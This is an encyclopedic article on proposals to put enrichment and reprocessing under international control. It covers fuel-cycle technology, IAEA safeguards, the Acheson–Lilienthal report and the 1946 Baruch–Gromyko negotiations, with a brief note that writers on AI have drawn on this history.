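# Proposals to put the sensitive nuclear fuel cycle under international control

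## The nuclear fuel cycle and where it can lead to a bomb

The nuclear fuel cycle is the chain of steps from mining uranium to making reactor fuel and handling it after use. Proposals for international control would place the parts of the civilian nuclear industry that can yield bomb material under international ownership, joint management or shared guarantees of supply. The United States made the first official proposal, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. Governments returned to the idea in the 1950s, after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and from 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called for multilateral control over weapon-usable material in civilian programmes. Most of these plans never took effect, but some narrower arrangements did, chiefly in Europe, where several states set up the enrichment companies Urenco and Eurodif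 in the 1970s. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used this history as a possible model for holding dangerous AI systems in shared facilities.

In 2004 ElBaradei appointed a group of experts from 26 states to review the options. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, chaired it. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), covers the technical facts that make some steps dangerous and the ways states might share those steps.

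### From the mine to used fuel

About 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element that differs only in the mass of its atoms) that splits readily and keeps a chain reaction going. Nearly all the rest are the heavier uranium-238. The most common power reactors need fuel with about 3.5 per cent uranium-235. To make it, a mill extracts uranium oxide from the ore, a conversion plant turns the oxide into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in the gas. A fuel factory then makes the enriched uranium into rods. After a few years in the reactor the fuel is spent, and the operator moves it into storage. From there it can go to permanent disposal deep underground or to a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates the uranium and plutonium from the waste.

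These steps can happen in different countries. The IAEA's experts cited a Finnish power plant that, over two years, had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and had it converted in three countries and enriched by three companies. A state can therefore run reactors without owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and most proposals for sharing such plants start from that fact.

Much of the fuel cycle is of little use to a bomb-maker. Natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, and reactor fuel made of low-enriched uranium (LEU, with less than 20 per cent uranium-235) must be enriched further. Reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. But this plutonium stays inside the spent fuel, among waste products so radioactive that nobody can handle the fuel without heavy shielding. That protection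 weakens as the radioactivity decays, which is one reason the group also looked at sharing the storage and disposal of spent fuel. To get bomb material out of a power programme, a state must either enrich uranium well beyond what its reactors need or reprocess spent fuel to separate the plutonium, which is why enrichment and reprocessing are the sensitive steps.

### Enrichment

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), which companies also use to state a plant's capacity and sell its services. A simplified count of atoms shows why the early percentage points take the most effort. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 3.5 per cent, a plant must remove 800 of the other atoms, leaving seven in 200. Reaching 20 per cent means removing only another 165, and reaching 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons, about 27 more. The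 count is simplified because real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste and separative work is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed.

According to the IAEA's experts, enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent takes about six-tenths of the separative work needed to reach weapon grade. Enriching it to 20 per cent, a level used in research reactors and the threshold for highly enriched uranium (HEU), takes about nine-tenths. A state that starts from commercial reactor fuel instead of natural uranium also needs less than a fifth as much uranium as feed.

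An enrichment plant built only to make reactor fuel does more than half the enrichment work needed for a weapon, and anyone who seized its stock of finished fuel would start with that work already done. The same technology can produce LEU or HEU, depending on how far the operators take the process. The group estimated that an established facility could make enough HEU for one explosive device in as little as a few months, if its operators chose to and nobody outside restrained them. It did not tie the estimate to a plant of any particular size, so the figure is only an order of magnitude.

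How easily a state could do this in secret depends on the technology. By 2005 two methods had reached commercial maturity. Gaseous diffusion, the older one, pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each pass enriches the gas so little that a plant needs over a thousand stages to reach reactor grade, and the pumping uses a lot of electricity. By the group's figures, producing ten million SWU a year takes some 3,000 megawatts, about the output of three large power reactors. Electricity came to around $60 of a market price of $90 to $110 per SWU. (At the group's assumed rate of three cents per kilowatt-hour, 3,000 megawatts running all year comes to nearly $80 per SWU, but either figure is more than half the price.) Such a plant would be too expensive for most states and hard for any state to hide.

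Gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas in fast cylinders, removed much of that obstacle. They use comparatively little electricity, and a small facility need not look like a major industrial site. The experts wrote that most industrialized countries could build one if cost did not matter, and that the machines needed to produce one bomb's worth of HEU would fit into a good-sized office conference room. They gave no production time, so the comparison is more useful for judging floor space than speed. They added that documents on early centrifuges had become easier to obtain, but advanced designs that run steadily at reasonable cost had not, and that nobody could reproduce twenty years of development experience in a few. These barriers hinder a bomb programme less than a commercial producer, because a bomb programme does not need to compete on price.

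### Reprocessing

The chemistry of reprocessing is more widely known than enrichment technology and uses more conventional industrial methods, and the plutonium it separates needs no enrichment before use in a weapon. The civilian case for reprocessing is that this plutonium can be mixed with uranium to make reactor fuel, known as mixed-oxide fuel, and that removing it reduces the volume of the most radioactive waste. According to the IAEA group's figures, the world's power reactors created about 89 tonnes of plutonium a year inside spent fuel in the early 2000s. Reprocessing plants separated about 19 tonnes of it, and fuel factories turned only about 13 of those into mixed-oxide fuel. The remaining six tonnes or so a year joined a growing stock of separated plutonium that no longer had the radiation of spent fuel to protect it.

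Few civilian reprocessing plants were operating then. All except one in Japan were in states that either had nuclear weapons or had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which all but five of its members renounce such weapons. Many of the proposals of the 1970s were driven by the worry that this would change and that plutonium would become an ordinary commodity.

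### What inspectors can and cannot detect

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has two conflicting tasks. Its statute directs it to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. It carries out the second task through safeguards, which use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements, which the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons. It carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities that year, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

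Safeguards work well at plants that a state has declared. Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with their own measurements of what enters and leaves. In a centrifuge plant licensed to enrich to 5 per cent or less, they can also enter the halls at short notice and take samples, in which microscopic particles reveal whether anyone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Secrecy complicates inspection, because owners want to protect their trade secrets and inspectorates prefer that their own staff not learn things that could help someone build a centrifuge. Even so, the IAEA's experts estimated that continuously verifying an enrichment plant would cost less than a thousandth as much as the enrichment itself. Reprocessing plants are harder and more expensive to monitor, since plutonium moves through them in complex chemical streams. The experts wanted inspectors involved from the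 design stage, as they had been at Rokkasho in Japan.

Undeclared plants are the weak point. To look for them, inspectors need the wider access and information that a state grants under an additional protocol, a supplement to its safeguards agreement. In 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force, and the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities for 75 of them. For 61 states it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The count for 2025 was again 75, with 63 states still under evaluation, according to a European Union statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), published by the EEAS, the Union's diplomatic service. A few states with very little nuclear material still have an old form of exemption that frees them from submitting an initial report and suspends the IAEA's right to inspect.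 The IAEA explained in 2025 that it has little basis for drawing any credible conclusion about these states.

Safeguards also depend on the state continuing to admit inspectors. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the expert group's figures, reaching that level takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to get to weapon grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that month, and inspectors have not returned to them. The estimate is now old, and nobody can check it. By November 2026 the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to AFP in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran had also declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan but never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about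 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Iran denies seeking a bomb and refuses to discuss renewed monitoring while it faces threats of further attack.

### Breakout and the right to nuclear energy

Breakout is a state's open or rapid turn from permitted nuclear activity to making bomb material. Inspectors can report a violation, but they cannot stop a government that no longer minds being detected. In 2005 the IAEA group had North Korea in mind, which had announced its withdrawal from the NPT after the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea was an imperfect example of breakout because it had acquired most of its nuclear material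 and plants before its safeguards agreement took effect.

The state hosting a shared plant could do the same by expelling the foreign staff, leaving the NPT and running the plant alone. The group thought multinational staffing would make this harder and would at least give other governments some warning, ideally within those three months. It also warned that a partner might take the know-how home and use it there, and that a state might use a declared plant as cover for a secret one, attributing suspicious purchases, trained staff and traces of enriched uranium to the declared plant.

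The group itself observed that states wanting nuclear weapons have historically pursued them directly through dedicated programmes, and that the civil fuel cycle has supported a weapons programme in only a few instances. This is a reasonable objection to worrying about civilian plants at all. Sharing civilian plants does not stop a state from building a military one in secret, but it can deprive such a state of its best excuse for owning the technology.

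International law makes it difficult to require states to share enrichment and reprocessing plants. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, provided they keep their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. It also commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. The IAEA's expert group interpreted this as leaving each member in good standing free to choose its own fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing, though some supplier states have disputed that interpretation. On the group's view, a rule confining these steps to multinational plants would change the treaty's bargain. The group expected states without nuclear weapons to accept such a rule only if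 it bound everyone and came with further disarmament. In the meantime, participation has to be voluntary.

### What states can pool

The group used "multilateral arrangement" for anything from a supply contract with extra guarantees to full co-ownership of a plant. It sorted the options into guaranteeing services without ownership (Type I), converting national plants into multinational ones (Type II) and building new joint plants (Type III). These types do not cover the more ambitious early plans, so the table is based on what states would share.

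| What states pool | How it works | Example | Expert group's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over the whole industry | An international body owns or controls all the dangerous activities | Baruch Plan, 1946 | None; it goes further than all three |
| A stock of material | States deposit plutonium or uranium, and a common keeper releases it on agreed terms | Talks on international plutonium storage, 1978–1982 | None, unless the stock backs a supply guarantee (Type I) |
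| A plant | Several states own, manage and staff it | Urenco | Type II or III |
| A plant's output | Partners finance the plant and receive fuel; the host keeps the technology | Eurodif | Type II or III |
| A guarantee of supply | Suppliers, governments or the IAEA promise fuel if a normal contract fails for political reasons | Fuel bank (a reserve of LEU) | Type I |

Ownership alone does not determine how much a partner does or learns. A state may only buy the product, or it may hold shares, help manage or operate the plant, or take part in research, design and construction. Its access to the technology can range from none to complete.

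This creates a conflict in the case for joint plants. Pellaud, writing in the IAEA's Bulletin in March 2005, called scrutiny by peers and partners the fundamental non-proliferation benefit of sharing. But the partners best placed to notice a diversion are those who work inside the plant, and they also learn the most about how to build another. To address this, the IAEA group favoured joint operation, as at Urenco, where the partners had already developed their own enrichment know-how. If most of them had not, it preferred Eurodif's arrangement, in which a single state keeps the technology.

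## Separating safe from dangerous activities in the Acheson–Lilienthal report

Any scheme for sharing the fuel cycle has to settle which activities states may no longer run on their own. Five American consultants gave the first detailed answer in March 1946. The United States, Britain and Canada had committed to seeking international control of atomic energy in November 1945, and in January the United Nations created a commission to work out the terms. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, needed a position for the American delegate, so on 7 January he asked a committee chaired by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to study the safeguards that would protect the United States. Its other members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of America's wartime science, and General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

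The committee decided that it could not judge safeguards without a specific plan, and on 23 January it appointed a Board of Consultants to write one. The board's chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They worked on little else for more than seven weeks, and visited Los Alamos and the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. At first they expected to list alternatives without recommending any, but within a month they had agreed on the essentials of a single plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) offered the plan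 as "a place to begin", and the State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion. It soon became known as *The Acheson–Lilienthal Report*, after the chairmen of the committee and the board.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The board began with the obvious plan in 1946, which was to outlaw the bomb, leave atomic plants under national control and send inspectors to check on them. A technical committee of the Manhattan Project helped the board study this plan.

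A power programme and a weapons programme use the same installations for most of the way from the mine to the finished material. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on looking for forbidden equipment. They have to work out what the owner intends to do with the product at every stage, because material could be diverted at any of them.

An inspector would need to know as much as the people he was checking. He could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle he had never heard of, and the field was changing fast. An agency that only inspected would fall behind, partly because good scientists would not want the work. The board thought the job would attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and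 probably students, were working. The board expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else would.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report gave most weight to rivalry between nations. As long as governments owned the plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes. Barnard and colleagues concluded that inspection could not withstand that pressure, however ingenious its technical methods.

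The world later adopted roughly the system the board had rejected. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), a course text on early control plans, points out that states may enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection. The board's technical case now looks too pessimistic, since inspectors can check a declared enrichment plant cheaply, although they account for material and do not try to follow every scientist. Its argument from rivalry has held up better, because inspectors have had most difficulty with plants that governments never declared and with governments that shut them out.

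### Making the activity itself the violation

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving an international agency the sole right to carry out the dangerous activities. Its first example was uranium mining. If any nation could mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who found a mine would have to follow the ore to see where it went. If only the agency could mine, a mine opened by anyone else would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The report called such a mine a "red light" that other governments could act on without waiting for proof of misuse. The same reasoning covered enrichment plants and reactors built to make plutonium.

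This rule defines what counts as a violation, but the agency would still have to find any illegal mine. The board expected geology and the size of the industry to help. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium, the other possible source of bomb material, was useless without some uranium. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, so the agency could limit its searches to certain regions and narrow them as surveys ruled areas out. A secret programme would also need so many large and unusual installations, from the mine to the bomb, that the board thought its existence "should be impossible to hide".

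Neither assumption held up well. Nuclear Policy 101 attributes to the board a belief that uranium was extremely scarce. The board's own wording was more careful. It called uranium relatively abundant across the world and expected prospectors to find many new sources, but thought that high concentrations were rare. Even that was too hopeful, since uranium later turned up where nobody had expected it in 1946, as Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. Having more places to search would bring back some of the burdensome inspection that the rule was meant to avoid.

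The board described the plants at Oak Ridge as huge and power-intensive and thought they would probably stay that way, but added that this was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges later made smaller plants that used less power possible. A national centrifuge plant would still plainly violate the board's rule, but a small one could go unnoticed for much longer than the diffusion plants the board had in mind.

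Mining interests objected for other reasons. President Truman had chosen the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations, and Baruch's mining engineer, Fred Searls, doubted that an agency could manage every source of ore. One mining executive predicted trouble over wages and over managers from many countries. John Hancock, also advising Baruch, said that a country would not surrender mines that produced uranium only as a by-product of a more important metal. The consultants would have let the agency sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary trade. That helps where uranium is the main product but does little for a country whose gold or copper mine also yields some uranium. Hancock preferred national mines under strict inspection. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. According to Wu, the two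 men never resolved the point, and Baruch's version of the plan dropped the demand that the agency own ore in the ground.

### The two lists

The board rejected giving the agency a total monopoly, which would have made the line simple to draw, because the restrictions would irritate people until they stopped supporting the plan and because an agency with no outside competitors would grow inbred. It therefore needed a test for which activities were dangerous. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an activity dangerous if it solves any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, or turning these into a weapon. An installation that could solve one of them after a subtle alteration also counts. Mining is therefore dangerous, even though a miner would still need an entire industry to make a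 weapon.

| Activity | Board's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium by any known method | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to a weapon |
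| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Involves no bomb material |
| Small research reactors with "denatured" fuel | Safe | Too little material, and in an unsuitable form |
| Power reactors with "denatured" fuel | Safe, with some supervision | Diverted fuel would take two or three years to turn into a few bombs |

The report's list of dangerous activities covers more than enrichment and reprocessing, the two sensitive steps on which later proposals concentrated. It starts with mining and includes both research on bombs and their manufacture. The board expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. It called power reactors a marginal case and wrote that an agency unable to keep re-examining the line would not deserve confidence.

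### Denaturing

Both kinds of safe reactor depended on denaturing. Denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium means mixing it with another isotope of the same element, which makes it hard to use in a bomb but leaves it usable in a reactor. A chemical plant cannot separate the two isotopes because they behave alike chemically. The added isotope is the common uranium-238 for uranium, and for plutonium it would be one of the heavier isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, that build up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. The board could not explain any of this in public because of secrecy.

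The plan depended heavily on denaturing, and Time magazine called the passage on it the "heart & soul" of the document. Without denaturing, the agency would have had to run almost every reactor of useful size, which would have brought the plan close to the total monopoly the board wanted to avoid. Denaturing allowed roughly half of all atomic power to be in national or private hands. The agency had to keep the other half because each kilowatt of safe reactor capacity needed about one kilowatt of dangerous reactor capacity to make its fuel.

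The board had acknowledged that a state with enough engineering skill could remove the denaturant, and that future discoveries might make denatured material usable as it was. Many readers missed these warnings, so Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to clarify the matter. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April, less than two weeks after the report was published. The scientists estimated that a state would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but might need only some months if it already had the plants. They said other governments should not count on denaturing to give them even a year's delay unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed. They added that some denatured materials could still be made to explode, though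 much less effectively.

That warning describes the later problem with low-enriched uranium, which is in effect denatured uranium and whose safety depends on who has an enrichment plant. The claim about plutonium proved less accurate. According to Nuclear Policy 101, some scientists advising the board already knew in 1946 that better weapon designs might overcome the drawbacks of mixed plutonium, and plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be made into powerful weapons. Wu wrote in 1972 that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice after 25 years, which seems fair for plutonium but too harsh for uranium.

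The power reactors that later became common also differ from the type the board had approved, which would use up its fuel without making new bomb material. Designers were to leave no room in it for extra uranium or thorium and to make its iron or lead structure impossible to remove. Most modern power reactors produce plutonium as they run. Because that plutonium can be used in weapons, these reactors are not safe by the board's standard.

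### The Atomic Development Authority

The board's proposed agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would be an operating company under the United Nations, with a charter that member states would negotiate and ratify. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, survey the world for more, and run the mines and refineries. It would take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and the American plutonium works at Hanford, and build others. Its plutonium reactors would generate electricity as a by-product. The Authority could deliver this electricity to the host state at the plant boundary, and the state would decide who received it.

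The Authority would also do research on atomic explosives. The board thought a complete ban on such research would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone ignorant of new dangers, while research by individual nations would revive the rivalry between them. Only the best-informed organization in the field could tell when a new discovery had made a safe activity dangerous.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would license the activities left to nations. It would keep ownership of all fissile material and lease denatured fuel to states, which could pass it on to their universities and companies. A state that wanted a reactor would submit the design for approval. The lease would give the Authority's staff a right to enter. The board expected them to come mostly as engineers offering advice, and thought they would notice more that way than formal inspectors could. Large-scale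 inspection would be confined to raw materials. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state to open the site.

Conant and Groves thought this was too little inspection. Conant considered free access for inspectors vital, and John McCloy, another member of Acheson's committee, wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged that hope because he did not believe an atomic agreement could settle the larger quarrel with Moscow. Lilienthal readily agreed to amend the draft for Conant and Groves, but, as Wu observes, its tone on inspection remained negative. Conant and Groves's worry was reasonable, since a court that can only request access offers little help against a state that refuses, and the board itself admitted that the procedure raised many unanswered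 questions.

The board wanted staff from many countries and believed that a body doing new science could recruit people a police force could not. Some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as committees of the US Congress oversee federal agencies. The board left the negotiators to settle compensation for seized ore, initial financing and the price of fuel.

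### Spreading the plants between countries

In 1946 every large atomic plant was in the United States, so other governments had to either trust American intentions or build their own plants. The board proposed putting the Authority's plants and stockpiles in several countries, under a plan written into the charter, so that no nation would have much more than another.

The Authority could not defend a plant against the army of the state around it, and a United Nations guard would be only a token. The board therefore relied on rival states having similar plants and on early warning. If one state seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know at once, and its rivals could seize the plants on theirs. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the first state would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war. To protect that interval, the Authority would keep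 its stocks of bomb material as small as it could, store them diluted or denatured where possible, and choose plant designs that were hard to misuse.

The one-year estimate was for the plants of 1946 and for a militarily important number of bombs. The IAEA group's later estimate of a few months is for a single device, but it suggests that the warning time would now be shorter.

Awkwardly, this arrangement would have put plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none, with strategy taking priority over any need for electricity in deciding where they went. It would also have reassured mainly the major powers, as the board's own wording acknowledged. If a neighbor seized the Authority's plants on its territory, a small state without any would have had to rely on others to respond. In 1947 the UN commission kept the principle of balance but, as Wu reports, wanted the treaty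 to set the distribution of plants and stocks, because it considered the question too important to leave to the agency.

A warning does not by itself stop a violation. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that enforcement in the board's plan depended on other states being ready to go to war and, if necessary, to arm themselves using the Authority's plants in their own regions. Baruch disliked relying on this and wanted penalties agreed in advance.

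The course text also questions the fear behind the design. The American officials who promoted international control assumed that whoever struck first with atomic bombs would win, since no defence was possible. In November 1945, before the board existed, the economist Jacob Viner argued that a country whose weapons survived the first blow could strike back, and that this prospect might deter the attack. If Viner was right, a system that caught most violations might have been good enough, and the United States could have asked for less. The board could answer that such deterrence requires several nations to hold protected atomic arsenals, which was the outcome it was trying to prevent.

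### The order of the handover

The consultants at first planned to say little about the transition from the American monopoly to the Authority, because they thought their job was to describe a workable system. Acheson's committee insisted that they say more. Bush argued that the United States had sent its armies home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so a handover in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand if another country double-crossed them. According to Wu, the consultants feared that a section on stages would imply distrust of other nations and make the plan look too American. They wrote it anyway because they reasoned that someone else would if they refused.

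The Acheson–Lilienthal report fixed only the first step, requiring the Authority to gain control of raw materials before it did anything else of importance. Negotiators could set the timetable for later transferring the production plants, the bomb stockpile and Los Alamos, and the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. If the scheme collapsed partway, the American plants would still be in the United States.

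Knowledge would also pass over in stages. Acheson's committee outlined four:

- enough theory for other governments to judge whether the plan could work;
- most of the remaining science, once the Authority existed;
- industrial know-how, when it was ready to run plants;
- the construction of the bomb, last of all, when it took up research on explosives.

The committee accepted that even the first disclosure carried some risk, because it might save as much as a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* notes that the monopoly would disappear anyway, and the board expected the position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. In 1945 Bush and Conant had estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build a bomb, while Groves had estimated twenty. The Soviet test came in 1949, so the advantage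 that the stages were meant to protect lasted only about four years.

The board thought the order of steps was open to negotiation and would affect whether other nations accepted the plan, but not whether it worked. That distinction was too neat, because the one step the board had fixed affected the two countries unequally. The Soviet Union would have to admit the Authority's geologists at the beginning, while the United States kept its bombs until a date nobody had yet set.

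## Settling votes, penalties and the order of steps in the Baruch Plan talks

The Acheson–Lilienthal report described an international Authority but left it to American diplomats to persuade the Soviet Union to join. They tried to do so in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), which the General Assembly created on 24 January 1946 on terms the great powers had settled in Moscow the month before. Its twelve members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada. According to Wu, the Soviet Union insisted that the Commission answer to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. In exchange, it accepted an American demand that the work proceed in stages. The veto and the stages became obstacles in the talks, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, later studied for lessons about AI.

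### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Baruch on 18 March 1946, largely to reassure Congress. Baruch was 75, and politicians of both parties trusted him. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee offered to confirm him without a hearing, after a written assurance that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and sign nothing without Congress. Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report because he thought it made him a "messenger boy". Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to work under him, partly to stay free to oppose his policies.

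Baruch and the consultants disagreed most sharply over punishment. The consultants considered the response to a violation a political matter outside their job, while Baruch thought that a plan without fixed penalties gave Americans too little security. When his team met the two groups, both unanimously opposed him because they thought penalties were unworkable in the politics of the time. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device but argued that nobody could have absolute security. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz also doubted that sanctions would work or that other states would accept them, but Truman sided with Baruch.

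In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the outline of the Authority and its monopoly of dangerous activities, but added a list of punishable offences and a demand that no state be able to veto punishment. He also loosened the terms of ownership. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. It would fully manage the plants that made bomb material and own their output, but it would have only "dominion" over uranium and thorium ore, in a form that could vary from one deposit to another. Baruch's delegation later explained that the Authority would own all uranium and thorium once mined, while nations could go on running mines under its controls.

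Baruch was less hopeful than the consultants about the margin of safety. He said the public had overestimated denaturing. The consultants had estimated that it would take a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. Baruch estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He argued that this shorter warning would leave governments no time to debate a response.

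The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority all its know-how, but only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch also said that a country needed a guarantee against biological, chemical and other weapons, and perhaps against war itself, before it gave up "winning weapons". He did not make this a formal condition, but anyone who took it as one could reasonably doubt that the United States would ever disarm, since no atomic authority could guarantee an end to war.

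### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a draft convention to ban atomic weapons. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation, summarized its terms in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986). The convention would last indefinitely and be open to every state. Its members would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and within three months of ratification would destroy any they had. Within six months each would pass a law severely punishing any breach as a crime against humanity.

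Gromyko left the question of control for later. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that he wanted two committees. One would study ways of preventing harmful uses, including policing and sanctions. The other would arrange an exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. That exchange might have given the Soviet Union early access to know-how that, under the American plan, would be withheld until the Authority was ready to run plants. Gromyko argued that nobody could keep the secret of atomic energy indefinitely, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, and American officials agreed.

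| Dispute | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block punishment | No state | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| What would be an offence | Having or using a bomb; having or separating bomb material; seizing the Authority's property; obstructing its work; running a dangerous project without its licence | Making, keeping or using atomic weapons |
| Who would punish | The nations together, with penalties fixed in the treaty | Each state under its own law; a committee would study international sanctions |
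| What would come first | International control, with American disarmament at the end | A ban and the destruction of all bombs, with control to follow |

### The veto

The United States reversed its own policy when Baruch proposed that all five permanent members of the Security Council give up the veto in atomic cases. During the drafting of the UN Charter, American officials had looked for a way to let the Council act against the wishes of a permanent member. They dropped the idea because the administration would not allow anyone to order American forces into action without its consent. The Soviet Union had made the veto a main condition of joining the UN.

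The rule applied equally to everyone, but only Poland supported the Soviet Union in the Commission, and Goldschmidt counted the other nine members as leaning towards the Americans. Without a veto, the Soviet government would have had to trust a body in which the United States could expect to win votes. The United States would also have given up its veto, but was much less likely to need it.

The clause would also have added less to enforcement than Baruch suggested. Even if a veto stopped the Council from ordering action, governments could still go to war over a violation on their own. If the violator were a great power, punishing it would mean a major war under any voting rules. Baruch's best answer was that a rule agreed in advance would save time and deny a violator legal cover. Even so, the clause gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. The Canadian delegate supported Baruch on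 the veto but suggested on 19 June that the Commission not worry too much about procedure yet and first settle what members had to agree on for any authority to exist.

Baruch softened the wording by the end of the year. Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow Baruch's proposed text of 5 December in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. Under that text, the permanent members would keep their veto but agree not to use it to shield a violator. The two versions would have had much the same effect for a government worried about being outvoted.

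### Penalties

Under Baruch's plan, a state would commit an offence by separating plutonium or running an enrichment plant without a licence, whatever it planned to do with the product. This followed the consultants' idea of making the activity itself the violation. Gromyko's draft banned only the weapons, so a state could have built every plant it needed to make them without breaking any rule. The two governments therefore disagreed about when a violation would begin as well as about who should punish it.

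Gromyko's arrangement was weak because a secret bomb programme would almost certainly be the work of a government, and his convention relied on that same government to prosecute it. Goldschmidt called the arrangement the very opposite of international inspection.

Baruch wanted punishment to be immediate and certain, and suggested that individuals could be tried on the principles applied to German leaders at Nuremberg. He left it to the nations to decide how severe the penalties should be. His advisers knew that the ultimate penalty might be war, but Baruch did not say who would fight it.

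### The sequencing problem

The dispute over the order of steps was harder to solve with better drafting, because each government wanted its rival to make the first dangerous concession. The table assumes that each plan went ahead as its sponsor described it.

| Step | American order: control first | Soviet order: ban first |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The Soviet Union is exposed. Foreign staff survey its uranium while the United States keeps its bombs and may build more. | The United States is exposed. It destroys its bombs within three months, with no inspectors in place. |
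| Middle | The Soviet Union is still exposed. It must give up bomb work while American bombs remain. The United States takes some risk as it hands over plants and know-how. | The United States is still exposed. Governments negotiate over control, and the Soviet Union can delay while working in secret. |
| End | The United States is exposed to any secret programme that inspectors have missed. | Both take some risk. Inspectors may miss secret plants, and the Soviet Union must admit them to declared ones. |
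| If the deal collapses after the opening | The United States has its bombs and new knowledge of Soviet territory. | The Soviet Union has its large army and an uninspected bomb project. |

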